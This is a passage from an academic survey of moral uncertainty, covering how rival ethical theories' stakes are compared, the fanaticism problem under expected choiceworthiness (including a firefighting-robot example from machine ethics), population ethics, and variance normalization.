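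The case used to match two theories can also favour one of them. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with a form of prioritarianism that takes the square root of the number of years a person lives. Giving someone nine more years is worth 9 on the utilitarian view, whatever their age. On the prioritarian view, it is worth √25 − √16 = 1 for someone aged 16, but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, for someone aged 64. Matching the theories on the younger person therefore means multiplying the prioritarian values by 9, while matching them on the older person means multiplying by about 17, which gives prioritarianism nearly twice as much influence.

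Christian Tarsney proposed matching theories on a shared kind of value instead of a shared case. If only pleasure matters on one theory, and both pleasure and beauty matter on another, then pleasure should count equally on both unless the agent has a reason to think otherwise. This gives the natural result that human lives count equally on two forms of utilitarianism that differ only about whether animals count. If an animal's life is worth half a human life on the view that includes animals, a world with 100 humans and 800 animals has a value of 500 on that view and 100 on the humans-only view.

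This anchor systematically gives more influence to theories on which more things have value. The effect on decisions about the future is enormous when one view counts only people who already exist and the other counts everyone who will ever live. MacAskill and colleagues put the number of existing people at 7 billion and the expected number of future people at tens of trillions or more, so total utilitarianism would determine almost every decision that affects the long run, even with a very small credence. They accept the comparison anyway. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have dominated any calculation of expected value, but that was no reason to think the destruction of the planet would matter less.

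The analogy is partly right, because a theory should not have its stakes reduced merely because they are large. But the loss of lives could be valued in the same way whether Teller's hypothesis was true or false, whereas a shared measure of value between moral theories still needs to be established.

Some theories share no values. In an example from *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, one theory values only happiness and another values only virtue, so neither includes a rate for trading one off against the other. A third theory that values both can sometimes provide one. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Abel, who is unsure whether only pleasure matters, only artistic and scientific accomplishment matters, or both do. He is certain how the two would weigh against each other if both mattered, and he can reasonably use that rate to compare the two theories that value only one of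 them. Beth shares his uncertainty but is certain that pleasure and accomplishment would be incomparable if both mattered, so she can just as reasonably treat the two simpler theories as incomparable. Whether there is a rate therefore depends on which other theories the agent takes seriously and what she believes about them.

Even when theories share values, using those values to compare them can produce a contradiction. Suppose that on one theory a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge, on a second a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty, and on a third a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. No common scale can keep pleasure, knowledge and beauty each at the same value on every theory that includes them. Tarsney replies that the agent should explain why one of these values changes between theories. MacAskill and colleagues object that this reply assumes the agent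 already has beliefs about how the theories compare, which a sceptic denies.

### Blame and regret

Another approach compares theories through a concept they all include. Sepielli briefly suggested using a paradigm, such as the difference between listening to music and killing for fun, as the standard, much as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. But this difference need not be equally large under egoism and utilitarianism. Under average utilitarianism, even a harmless choice that affects only oneself, such as whether to have a cup of tea, matters less the more people there are.

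Blame looks more promising, since graver wrongs usually deserve more of it. The gap between two options on one theory would equal a gap on another if choosing the worse option deserved the same degree of blame in both cases. Hedden objects that theories may differ about blame for reasons unrelated to what is at stake. One theory may imply that nobody deserves blame because nobody has free will. On some consequentialist theories, whether to blame someone depends on the effects of blaming them.

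MacAskill and colleagues try to avoid this by using the blame that would be fitting, whether or not anyone ought to express it. They must also assume that moral theories cannot disagree about how fitting blame relates to the strength of reasons. They still reject the account because it cannot explain where a precise scale of blameworthiness comes from. It may also get the explanation backwards, since stronger reasons against an act are probably what make it deserve more blame.

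The choice of attitude would matter a great deal for views of the future. People readily blame someone for breaking a promise or injuring an identifiable victim, but seldom for failing to bring happy people into existence. An anchor based on blame would tend to increase the stakes on theories of rights and duties and reduce those on total utilitarianism. An anchor based on fitting regret might do the opposite, since the loss of a vast and happy future could be deeply regrettable even if nobody was to blame. A total utilitarian has no reason to accept blame as the measure, just as someone who thinks morality mainly concerns what people owe to one another has no reason to accept regret.

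### A universal scale

The account that MacAskill and colleagues defend draws on a dispute about mass. Comparativists hold that facts about mass are fundamentally facts about how objects compare, such as one being heavier than another. Absolutists hold that each object has a mass of its own, and that these masses explain how objects compare. An absolutist can therefore distinguish our world from one in which everything is twice as massive, even though objects compare in the same way in both. MacAskill and colleagues are absolutists about choiceworthiness. They hold that each option has an absolute degree of choiceworthiness, and that the same scale of degrees applies whichever moral theory is true.

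This makes it possible to distinguish a theory from an amplified version of it. Theory Tᵢ is an amplified version of Tⱼ if, for every option A,

CWᵢ(A) = k × CWⱼ(A) + c, with k greater than 1.

The two theories agree about every choice and every gamble, but every difference between options is k times as large on Tᵢ.

To show that the distinction makes sense, MacAskill and colleagues describe another Sophie, who values the welfare of her family and friends more than that of strangers. She then becomes convinced that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might conclude that relationships add no value, so her family matters only as much as she had thought strangers did. Or she might conclude that she stands in a morally important relationship to everyone, so strangers matter as much as she had thought her family did. These two forms of utilitarianism always recommend the same acts, but it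 would be fitting for her to be disappointed only by the first. If she had 80 per cent credence in a non-consequentialist theory and 20 per cent in one of these forms, MEC would follow utilitarianism more often with the second form, which gives everyone's welfare more value.

This example directly challenges the sceptics' second premise, because the two forms of utilitarianism have the same ranking but different explanations of why welfare matters. It is persuasive, but it doesn't require an absolute scale, because Sophie can tell the two versions apart by comparing each with her earlier view. A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that doubling the stakes on every theory at once means anything.

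The account also assumes that moral properties exist. MacAskill and colleagues concede that a theory that depends on comparativism may not be comparable with one that depends on absolutism. Tarsney raised the further difficulty that two people could divide their credence in the same way while every theory one of them considers is an amplified version of the other's. They would make all the same choices, so their behaviour would not reveal the difference. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this is possible and suggest that the choiceworthiness properties in the actual world determine which scale a person's beliefs refer to. If two such people pooled their opinions without knowing which scale each was using, they could not tell whether their numbers matched.

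The universal scale does not favour any theory. It replaces the search for an exchange rate with the question of how much credence to have in each amplified version of a theory. MacAskill and colleagues would answer this with the usual methods of moral philosophy, such as intuitions about cases. They think it clear, for example, that one should have very little credence in a version of prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism.

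But even a small credence in an amplified version of a theory can matter. Suppose 99 per cent of an agent's credence in a theory is in its ordinary version and 1 per cent is in a version with stakes 1,000 times as large. On average, the theory's stakes are multiplied by 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so it has about eleven times the influence of the ordinary version alone, and larger multipliers lead to fanaticism.

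### Comparisons built from the agent's own judgements

Jacob Ross also suggested explaining comparisons through the choices they would make rational. Suppose the choice between a veal cutlet and a vegetarian wrap matters a hundred times as much on Peter Singer's theory as on a traditional one. On Ross's proposal, part of what this means is that it is rational to order the wrap if one's credence in Singer's theory is above about 1 per cent.

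*An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (Riedener 2020) develops this idea formally. Suppose that each theory's ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the agent's judgements about what is better given her uncertainty also satisfy them, and that those judgements respect any agreement among the theories. One can then assign numbers to the theories so that the agent's judgements match expected value. For example, if she thinks the society should settle other stars once credence in the growth view exceeds 25 per cent, she treats the stakes on that view as three times those on the stewardship view, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1.

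This account gives comparisons a clear meaning without requiring a scale of moral properties. But Hedden considers it circular if MEC is meant to tell people what to do given only their credences, because they must already know what to do in some cases of uncertainty. MEC could still help them make their judgements consistent, but Hedden has few intuitions about such cases and suspects that most readers are the same. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar objection. They imagine Kate, who has 20 per cent credence in Singer's view of charity and 80 per cent in common-sense views. It seems that she should donate because more is at stake on Singer's view, and people do not first decide that she should donate and then work out how much is at stake.

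The account also gives a theory more influence the more readily the agent acts on it when she is in doubt. If people could choose their judgements freely, somebody who disliked the growth view could make its stakes as small as she wanted. Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, guards against this by holding that correct comparisons result from ideal deliberation governed by epistemic norms. One candidate norm is conservatism, on which people should revise their beliefs no more than new evidence requires. Under this norm, someone who has always thought that only pleasure matters, and now begins to take beauty seriously, should keep assigning pleasure the same value as before.

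Riedener thus avoids both arbitrary preference and a realm of absolute values. But conservatism preserves the beliefs people start with. If one person has always felt sure of the value of human welfare and another of the value of animal welfare, each will keep that value fixed when considering a new view. They could both follow the norm correctly and still compare the same two theories at different rates.

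### Whether both sides could accept an anchor

*Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi, 2022) describes two invented characters who help show when an anchor is justified. One of them, Extani, cannot decide whether to eat fish because he is torn between Singer's theory and the theory of W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that people have several distinct basic duties. Even if each philosopher had written down a function to maximize, Extani would have no reason to think the two functions used the same unit.

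Inti's uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. If animal suffering hardly matters, she scores eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1, for the frustration of going without. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, she still scores avoiding the fish at −1 but scores eating it at −6. She finds both assumptions equally likely, so the expected value is −2.5 for eating and −1 for avoiding, and she should avoid the fish. Aboodi argues that Inti's comparison can be justified because she built both hypotheses herself, using a single unit.

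A society divided over its future is much more like Extani than Inti, because its members take their views from different traditions and no one person built them all. Even when two views differ on only one question, the anchor can be in dispute. MacAskill and colleagues describe Thomas, who valued human welfare ten times as much as animal welfare and then came to value them equally. He might conclude that animals matter more than he had thought or that humans matter less. Suppose that a society splits its credence equally between Thomas's old and new views, and that it can give the same benefit either to one human or to each of three animals.

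| | Old view | New view, human welfare held fixed | New view, animal welfare held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help one human | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Help three animals | 3 | 30 | 3 |

If human welfare has the same value on both views, MEC favours the animals by 16.5 to 10. If animal welfare has the same value on both, MEC favours the human by 5.5 to 3. Each assumption rests on something the two views appear to share, but supporters of the old view have reason to reject the one about human welfare, and supporters of the new view have reason to reject the one about animal welfare.

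Even with credence split evenly between the two anchors, the result depends on which view's numbers are held fixed. With the old view's numbers fixed as in the table, the animals win by 9.75 to 7.75. One could equally fix the new view's numbers, at 1 for the human and 3 for the animals. The old view's numbers would then be 10 and 3 when animal welfare is the anchor and 1 and 0.3 when human welfare is, and the human would win by 3.25 to about 2.33. Choosing which view to hold fixed is therefore itself a judgement about what is at stake.

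Saving a human life is important on both utilitarianism and a theory of rights, but treating it as equally valuable on both could still overstate the stakes on utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues report an argument by Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel that people have a special dignity only if they have rights, so humans would be less valuable if utilitarianism were true. MacAskill and colleagues reply that there could be a version of utilitarianism on which people have rights not to be killed and equally strong rights to be saved. However, few utilitarians would let their opponents choose which version to use in the comparison.

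Both sides can accept an anchor only if they agree on how much something they both value would be worth if either side were right. Such agreement is plausible when two people disagree only about one addition to a shared outlook, such as whether beauty matters as well as pleasure. For most rival views of the long-run future, none of the proposed anchors meets this condition, so setting the exchange rate requires a moral judgement that supporters of at least one view could reasonably reject.

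## Theories that claim enormous stakes

Even if everyone agreed on a common unit, MEC could still let a view that hardly anyone believes decide the outcome. In Baker's case of the lie, the Kantian theory prevailed at a credence of 1 per cent because the gap between the options was 110 times as large under that theory as under utilitarianism. For rival views of the long-run future, that factor can reach billions.

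### How small a credence is enough

Suppose an agent has credence p in a theory on which option B is better than option A by an amount D. On her other theories, which share the remaining credence of 1 − p, A is better than B by d on average. MEC favours B when

p × D > (1 − p) × d, or equivalently D/d > (1 − p)/p.

A theory with 10 per cent credence therefore outweighs the others if its stakes are more than 9 times theirs. At 1 per cent the threshold is 99 times, and at one in a million it is 999,999 times. Any theory with credence above zero can outweigh the others if its stakes are large enough.

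Baker gives a bare example with a moderate theory and a fanatical one.

| | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | Fanatical theory (credence 0.00001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Second option | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

The stakes are about 200,000 times as large on the fanatical theory, twice what the condition requires. Under MEC, the agent should choose the second option, although she is almost certain it is worse. Baker compares this with Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. If you multiply every reward by its probability, a large enough promise should persuade you to hand it over, however little you trust the stranger.

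### One galaxy or twenty billion

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our civilization could affect 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources used well, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. On a bounded view, value has an upper limit, and if that limit is low, a single galaxy might be enough to come close to it.

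In a hypothetical choice, one option guarantees one flourishing galaxy, and the other is a coin toss between 20 billion flourishing galaxies and extinction. On both views, extinction has a value of 0 and one flourishing galaxy has a value of 1. On the bounded view, further galaxies add almost no value.

| | Linear view | Bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| One galaxy for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss for all 20 billion | 10 billion | about 0.5 |

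The coin toss is better by about 10 billion on the linear view and worse by about 0.5 on the bounded view, so the stakes differ by a factor of 20 billion. MEC favours the toss if credence in the linear view is above about 5 in 100 billion. If the chance of winning were one in a thousand, and extinction otherwise almost certain, a credence of about 5 in 100 million would still be enough.

The calculation assumes that all the galaxies are equally valuable on the linear view and worth nothing if humanity leaves them alone. It also assumes that the bounded view limits the value of what humanity adds, not the value of the universe as a whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the whole universe is probably vast and home to many other civilizations, so humanity could change its total value only slightly. Over such a small change, even a curve that eventually flattens is almost a straight line,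 so a view that limits the value of the whole universe would agree with the linear view in practice.

The most important assumption is that one galaxy has the same value on both views. Suppose instead that both views give all 20 billion galaxies together a value of 1. One galaxy is then worth almost nothing on the linear view and almost 1 on the bounded view. The coin toss gains about 0.5 on the linear view and loses about 0.5 on the bounded view, so the linear view now needs a credence of about one half to prevail, ten billion times as much as before.

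Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this second way of matching because they find its implications absurd. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone who had matched the views at the best feasible future would have had to cut the weight of the linear view by a factor of a billion, even in choices between options whose size had not changed.

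They prefer to compare views in pairs. Suffering seems to be equally bad on an unbounded view and on a view that limits only the value of good things. Good things seem to have the same value on that second view and on a view with limits in both directions. Linking the two comparisons makes the stakes highest on the unbounded view, so they think unbounded views should "loom larger" in decisions under uncertainty. They also mention a counterargument. Someone who held an unbounded view, and did not yet know what kind of universe she lived in, would want most of her influence in universes where far more value was possible than in ours, and would accept very little influence here in exchange.

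### When more people exist

A similar takeover happens in population ethics, which concerns choices that affect how many people will ever live. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, apply the reasoning behind MEC to an agent who is unsure which theory of population is right. Her credence is divided among several kinds of view:

- the total and average views;
- "variable value" views, on which each additional life adds less than the one before;
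- person-affecting views, on which the only lives that count are those of people who already exist, or who will exist whatever we choose.

"Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology" considers adding one person to the world, risking extinction for a small benefit to the present generation, and paying to settle other planets. In each case, if the agent has any credence in the total view, the option that is best on that view prevails once the population is large enough.

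Suppose that existing people have an average wellbeing of 100 and one extra person would have 20. Adding that person is a gain of 20 on the total view. On the average view it is a loss of 0.8 if there are 99 existing people, and of 0.00008 if there are 999,999. If we compare these numbers directly, the total view needs a credence of nearly 4 per cent to prevail in the smaller population but only about 4 in a million in the larger one. If we multiply the average view's values by a fixed number, the total view still prevails once the population is large enough. Multiplying them by the size of the population would prevent this, since the loss would stay at 80, but Greaves and Ord assume that the rate of exchange between theories does not vary with population size.

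Proponents of variable value theories wanted a theory that resembles the total view when few people exist and the average view when many do. An agent who follows MEC while unsure about these theories does the opposite.

Greaves and Ord also assess whether real populations are large enough. They consider a total view and a person-affecting view that agree on the value of wellbeing for people who already exist. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century, and the present generation could give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime wellbeing to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The sacrifice would lose the equivalent of 7 million lives and save an expected 700 million. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1 per cent in the total view is enough to favour the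 sacrifice.

In the space settlement example, 100,000 new planets are each inhabited for 200,000 years by a tenth of Earth's population, with half its quality of life. To start settlement, people must accept a 10 per cent lower quality of life for a century. The gain would be 100 million times the loss, so a credence of about 1 in 100 million in a theory that counts this gain is enough for the expected gain to match the loss. Even if there were only ten settlements and each lasted a thousand years, the gain would be about 50 times the loss.

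The view that prevails need not be the total view. On a critical-level view, an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some level α. Greaves and Ord show that 40 per cent credence in the total view and 10 per cent in a critical-level view have the same effect as 50 per cent credence in a single view with a critical level of α/5. If future people's wellbeing would be below this combined level, the combined view still prevails, but MEC then recommends against a larger population.

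Whether a theory can resist the total view depends on how quickly its stakes grow with the size of the future. If every new settlement is likely to contain some suffering, a view that counts only suffering has stakes that grow as fast as the total view's, so it can resist. A view that is mainly about the people alive today, or about keeping a particular promise, usually has the same stakes however many planets are involved.

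MEC therefore leads to a version of Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of people with splendid lives, MEC ranks some much larger population higher, even though its members' lives are barely above the combined critical level. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy for readers who see this result as a reason to reject MEC. They also think the conclusion is easier to accept from MEC than from the total view. Most rival theories imply that the splendid population is only modestly better, whereas on the total view the larger one can be better by any amount.

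Some rivals of the total view may disagree with it less than they appear to. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show that average utilitarianism converges on a critical-level view when enough people exist whom our choices cannot affect. In the example above, adding someone changes the average in proportion to the gap between their wellbeing and 100, so 100 acts as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population may be large enough for this to matter. If so, an average utilitarian would also attach great importance to the number of future people, whether or not they used MEC.

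### Infinite stakes and amplified copies

On some theories the stakes are infinite, because an act is absolutely forbidden or earns an eternal reward. Suppose an agent has 0.2 per cent credence in a religion on which leaving Earth is infinitely wrong, and 0.1 per cent in another on which it is infinitely good. The expected choiceworthiness of settling other planets then includes both plus and minus infinity, so it is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that this problem, left unaddressed, "simply breaks MEC". Baker thinks many people have some credence that each option is infinitely good and some that it is infinitely wrong, in which case MEC would give them no verdict on any option.

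One remedy is to choose the option with the highest chance of an infinite gain, after subtracting its chance of an infinite loss. Baker objects that finite values stop mattering under this rule. Suppose one option offers a tiny chance of an infinite good, an even tinier chance of an infinite evil and, almost certainly, an enormous amount of extreme suffering. Another guarantees an astronomical but finite amount of whatever is best in life. The rule favours the first option because its chance of an infinite good is greater than its chance of an infinite evil.

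Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio propose representing infinite values with surreal numbers, which obey more of the rules of ordinary arithmetic. The surreal number ω is larger than every finite number, but half of ω is smaller than ω, and ω − ω is 0. In the example, the two religions now contribute 0.001ω − 0.002ω = −0.001ω to the expected choiceworthiness of settlement. This sum is defined, but it is lower than any finite number, so settlement loses however good it is on the theories that share the other 99.7 per cent of the agent's credence. Lexical rules, which compare infinite values first and use finite ones only to break ties, give the same result. Both remedies end the paralysis, but the theories with infinite stakes then completely determine the choice.

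Finite theories can cause the same trouble through their amplified copies, whose stakes can be any number of times larger on the universal scale. Suppose an agent gives half her credence in a theory to a copy scaled by 4, a quarter to one scaled by 16, an eighth to one scaled by 64, and so on, with 1/2ᵏ in the copy scaled by 4ᵏ. The average scale is

(1/2 × 4) + (1/4 × 16) + (1/8 × 64) + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + …

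which grows without limit. It would still do so if her credence in the whole family of copies were one in a trillion. If she has a similar family of copies of an opposing theory, the expectation is again undefined.

Greaves and Ord call such theories "hysterical" and think the problem is easy to avoid by giving them very low credence. That works for a single amplified copy, but an infinite family requires credences that fall faster than the stakes rise. For example, if the agent had credence 7/8ᵏ in the copy scaled by 4ᵏ, the average scale would be only 7. Given Baker's argument, it is hard to see what could justify one pattern of credences over another. A theory and its amplified copies give the same verdicts for the same reasons and are equally simple, so only raw intuition about how much morality matters can separate them.

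### Four defences

MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism also arises when people are uncertain about facts, and that the best solution there is likely to be the best solution for moral uncertainty too. They also discuss normalizing theories by their variance, which prevents a theory from dominating the decision just because it claims enormous stakes, but has other drawbacks. Baker examines the main solutions that decision theorists have proposed for fanaticism and finds that none transfers easily to moral uncertainty.

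Some decision theorists hold that the value a rational person attaches to outcomes must have an upper limit. If every moral theory had a low enough limit, none could imply astronomical stakes. But on the total view, each additional happy person adds as much value as the last. Baker cites Bradley Monton's remark that one can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that the later ones matter just as much as the earlier ones. One can formulate a total view with a limit, but an agent with any credence in the unlimited version still faces the problem. To give that version no credence, she would have to be certain that it is irrational to let the value one places on something like happy days of life grow without limit, and Baker thinks nobody is entitled to that certainty.

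Another defence relies on risk aversion. In Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person gives unlikely gains less weight than their probability, perhaps by squaring the probability. In the example of the moderate and fanatical theories, the second option would then need a score of about 50 billion on the fanatical theory to win, compared with about 500,000 under MEC. The fanatical theory can still decide the choice, but only when it assigns much higher stakes. A person could instead treat very small probabilities as zero, but she would then treat a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom as simply a gain of a penny.

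Baker takes more seriously a version that converts choiceworthiness into a utility with an upper limit and then maximizes expected utility. With a limit of 100, the fanatical theory's million becomes 100, and the first option wins by about 10 to 5. But the limit also hides differences that should matter. Suppose an agent has 49 per cent credence in a theory on which option A is better by 100,000, and 51 per cent in a theory on which option B is better by 10,000. Both gaps shrink to about 100, so B wins by 51 to 49, although ten times as much is at stake on the first theory.

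The agent should also doubt whether risk aversion is appropriate when the risk is of doing wrong. If she has some credence in plain MEC and some in the cautious rule, she must decide between two methods that disagree. As the stakes on the fanatical theory grow, this choice matters more according to MEC but hardly more according to the cautious rule. The original problem therefore recurs in the choice between methods. Baker mentions that one could escape it by holding that people ought to follow the correct decision theory whatever they believe about it. This would be an odd position for a defender of MEC, a method that exists because people are unsure what is correct.

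A further defence is to leave out any theory you know to be false, even if you still have a little credence in it. You plausibly know that the mugger is lying. Baker doubts that anyone similarly knows that the distant future does not matter enormously, or that absolutism is false, since thinkers such as Kant and Anscombe accepted it. Baker also argues that nobody can rule out every amplified theory. Suppose a copy counts as fanatical when its stakes are at least k times the original's. If you reject the copy scaled by exactly k because it is fanatical, you could easily have made the same judgment about a copy scaled by slightly less than k, which is not fanatical. Your judgment is therefore too unreliable to be knowledge. This argument applies only to copies near the threshold, and someone might still know that far more extreme ones are false. Baker's case against this defence therefore rests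 mostly on absolutism and the importance of the distant future.

The last option is to accept fanaticism. According to Baker, people would then have to make it a top priority to find out which high-stakes theories are most plausible, which would mean considering ever larger infinities and studying comparative religion and mysticism. They would have to live by whichever infinite-stakes theory came out ahead. Baker considers this absurd enough to count heavily in favour of methods that do not multiply credences by stakes, such as My Favourite Theory and the moral parliament, although some forms of bargaining remain a little fanatical.

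### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Fanaticism is hard to remove because every way of ranking gambles has some unattractive feature. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and reducing the probability by 0.1 per cent. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living beyond tonight.

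They prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three features:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite one.
- On a timid theory, there are cases in which no increase in a prize, however vast, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- On an intransitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

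The proof has the same structure as the story. If a theory is not timid, some increase in the prize always compensates for a slight fall in probability. A series of such trades reduces the probability from certainty to as close to zero as one likes. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the original certain prize, so the theory is reckless.

A gentler series of trades shows how this applies to the future. Suppose a society is sure of one flourishing galaxy and can repeatedly double the number of galaxies by giving up a tenth of its remaining chance of success. After 34 trades it would have a 2.8 per cent chance of about 17 billion galaxies and a 97.2 per cent chance of nothing. On a linear view, every trade is an improvement. To prefer the one sure galaxy to the final gamble, the society must reject some trade along the way or deny that a series of improvements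 adds up to an improvement.

Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory that respects some very weak principles must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good for certain. They also show that such a theory conflicts with plausible principles of dominance. The classic illustration is the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so the gamble seems better than every one of its possible results. The amplified copies of a theory produce the same kind of sum.

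Timidity has its own problems. If value has an upper limit, the importance of what we do here can depend on how much good exists in remote galaxies that we cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation hid a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If it was terrible, the same benefit adds much more. A timid theory can therefore favour long shots too. It might require people in this utopia to pass up a benefit that everyone would receive if the past was good, in favour of one that only a few would receive if the past was terrible.

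Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent who applies expected utility theory to her moral uncertainty, and has any credence in recklessness, must be reckless herself. Under MEC, for example, making the prize a thousand times larger can offset a credence of one in a thousand in a linear view. Someone who wants to avoid fanaticism must therefore be certain that every reckless view is wrong, or combine theories by some other method. If that method ranks gambles at all, it must be timid or intransitive.

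The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) replies to Beckstead and Thomas that formal decision theory breaks when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational, as they have for most of history. This is sensible advice for someone who meets the devil on her deathbed, but it is less useful for choosing a long-run future. In that choice the values are huge from the start, and a society that set MEC aside would still need a way to choose.

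### Fanaticism in artificial agents

Computer scientists took up the problem because they wanted machines to respect the variety of people's moral views. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) gave a formal definition of fanaticism, which they said earlier work lacked. In their example, a firefighting robot can save one person who has collapsed in the room on the right, or break into the room on the left, where there is an even chance of finding four people. The robot has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room at −1 and the right at −2, and 1 per cent in a deontological theory that scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. Expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot chooses the right room. The difference between the rooms is 9,000 times as large on the deontological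 theory as on the utilitarian one, and any factor above 99 would have led to the same choice.

Szabo and colleagues call a method k-fanatical if, for any initial theories and options, one can add theories with a combined credence of at most k that alone determine the ranking. They don't count cases where an improbable theory only breaks a tie between the others. They prove that MEC is k-fanatical for every k above zero. They think this defeats the democratic purpose of including several moral views, because a society is unlikely to trust machines that can ignore what nearly everyone believes.

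They propose two replacements. One discards the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a chosen share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. Trimming 10 per cent at each end removes the deontological theory from the robot's calculation, so the robot goes left. The other uses the median score, weighted by credence, and is not fanatical at all.

Both rules achieve this by ignoring stakes. If one theory has more than half the credence, the median follows it whatever the others imply. Szabo and colleagues suggest moderate trimming as a compromise. The rules also need more than a common unit, because finding the extreme scores requires comparing the levels of different theories. Adding the same number to all of one theory's scores can therefore change which theory is trimmed, and for most moral theories that number is arbitrary.

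### The case for letting stakes count

Defenders of MEC can reply that hedging is meant to be sensitive to stakes. Greaves and Ord compare moral uncertainty with ordinary decisions. Nobody should accept a bet that pays £10 if a coin lands heads and costs £1,000 if it lands tails, even though the two outcomes are equally likely. People who think the chance of theft on a given day is below 5 per cent still lock their bicycles, because turning a key is much less trouble than losing a bicycle, and doing so doesn't show a bias towards believing that thieves are about.

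On this account, greater influence for a high-stakes theory need not be favouritism. The rule does not refer to any particular theory, and it favours different theories in different cases, such as Kantian ethics in Baker's case of the lie, the deontological theory in the robot's case and the total view when planets are at issue. Greaves and Ord note that the total view loses in some other situations, where more is at stake on rival theories. Overruling the low-stakes theory also does little harm by that theory's own standard. In their extinction case, the loss on the person-affecting view is 0.1 per cent of one generation's wellbeing, while the alternative on the total view is an expected loss of hundreds of millions of lives.

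Some of MEC's critics rely on the same intuition. Baker objects to a limit on utility because it hides a tenfold difference in stakes, and to normalization because it ignores such differences altogether. Anyone who accepts these objections believes that a theory should sometimes have more influence than its credence alone gives it. The remaining disagreement is about how much more, and the trilemma makes it hard to find a principled place to stop.

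This defence answers the equal-say test, because if more is at stake on one theory than on another, giving them equal influence would ignore something important about the decision. But it works only if the comparison of stakes is sound. In the choice between one galaxy and 20 billion, matching the views at a different point changed the credence needed for a takeover from 5 in 100 billion to one half, and nothing in either view determines which point is right.

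The defence is much less help in showing that the rule passes the acceptance test, which requires that someone who still holds a view could have reason to follow the rule. Ordinary hedging is attractive partly because stakes vary, so a person who gives way on small matters can expect to prevail on large ones. A supporter of a bounded view cannot expect this in decisions about the long-run future, because the stakes are higher on the linear view in nearly all of them. She would lose almost every time, even if her view had 99.9999 per cent of the credence.

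## Giving every theory the same variance

Normalization is meant to stop theories with high stakes from determining nearly every decision. It rescales every theory to the same spread before MEC is applied, to give theories with equal credence equal influence.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, distinguish three purposes for normalization. It might reveal how much is really at stake on each theory, prevent fanaticism even where the real stakes are known, or provide a common scale for theories that lack one. MacAskill and colleagues use it only for the third purpose in their book. Andrew Sepielli objects that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so if little is at stake on a theory, the numbers should reflect that. This is a good objection to the first purpose. It is weaker where there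 is no fact about how the stakes compare, and weaker still in a society, where a rule that neglects a view also neglects the people who hold it.

### Measures of spread

Ted Lockhart made the earliest proposal of this kind, the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. Within each decision, every theory's best option counts as equally right and every theory's worst option as equally wrong. This amounts to dividing each theory's values by their range, the maximum minus the minimum. Lockhart compared this to counting every vote equally, however strongly the voters feel.

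Sepielli thought the choice of range was arbitrary, and asked why we should not instead equalize the distance between the best option and the average one (max-mean). The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar point about comparing people's preferences, using a rule that in effect equalizes the distance between the average option and the worst one (mean-min).

Variance voting uses every option. Let m(A) be option A's measure, its share of the space of options. A theory's mean μ and variance σ² are

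μ = Σ m(A) × CW(A)

σ² = Σ m(A) × (CW(A) − μ)²

and its standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance. The method has three steps:

1. For each theory, subtract the mean from every option's value and divide by the standard deviation, which gives z(A) = (CW(A) − μ)/σ.
2. Multiply each z(A) by the credence in the theory, and add up the results for each option.
3. Choose an option with the highest total.

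Subtracting the mean is only for convenience, because it changes every option's total by the same amount. If a theory assigns every option the same value, its standard deviation is zero, and one leaves the theory as it is because it cannot affect the choice.

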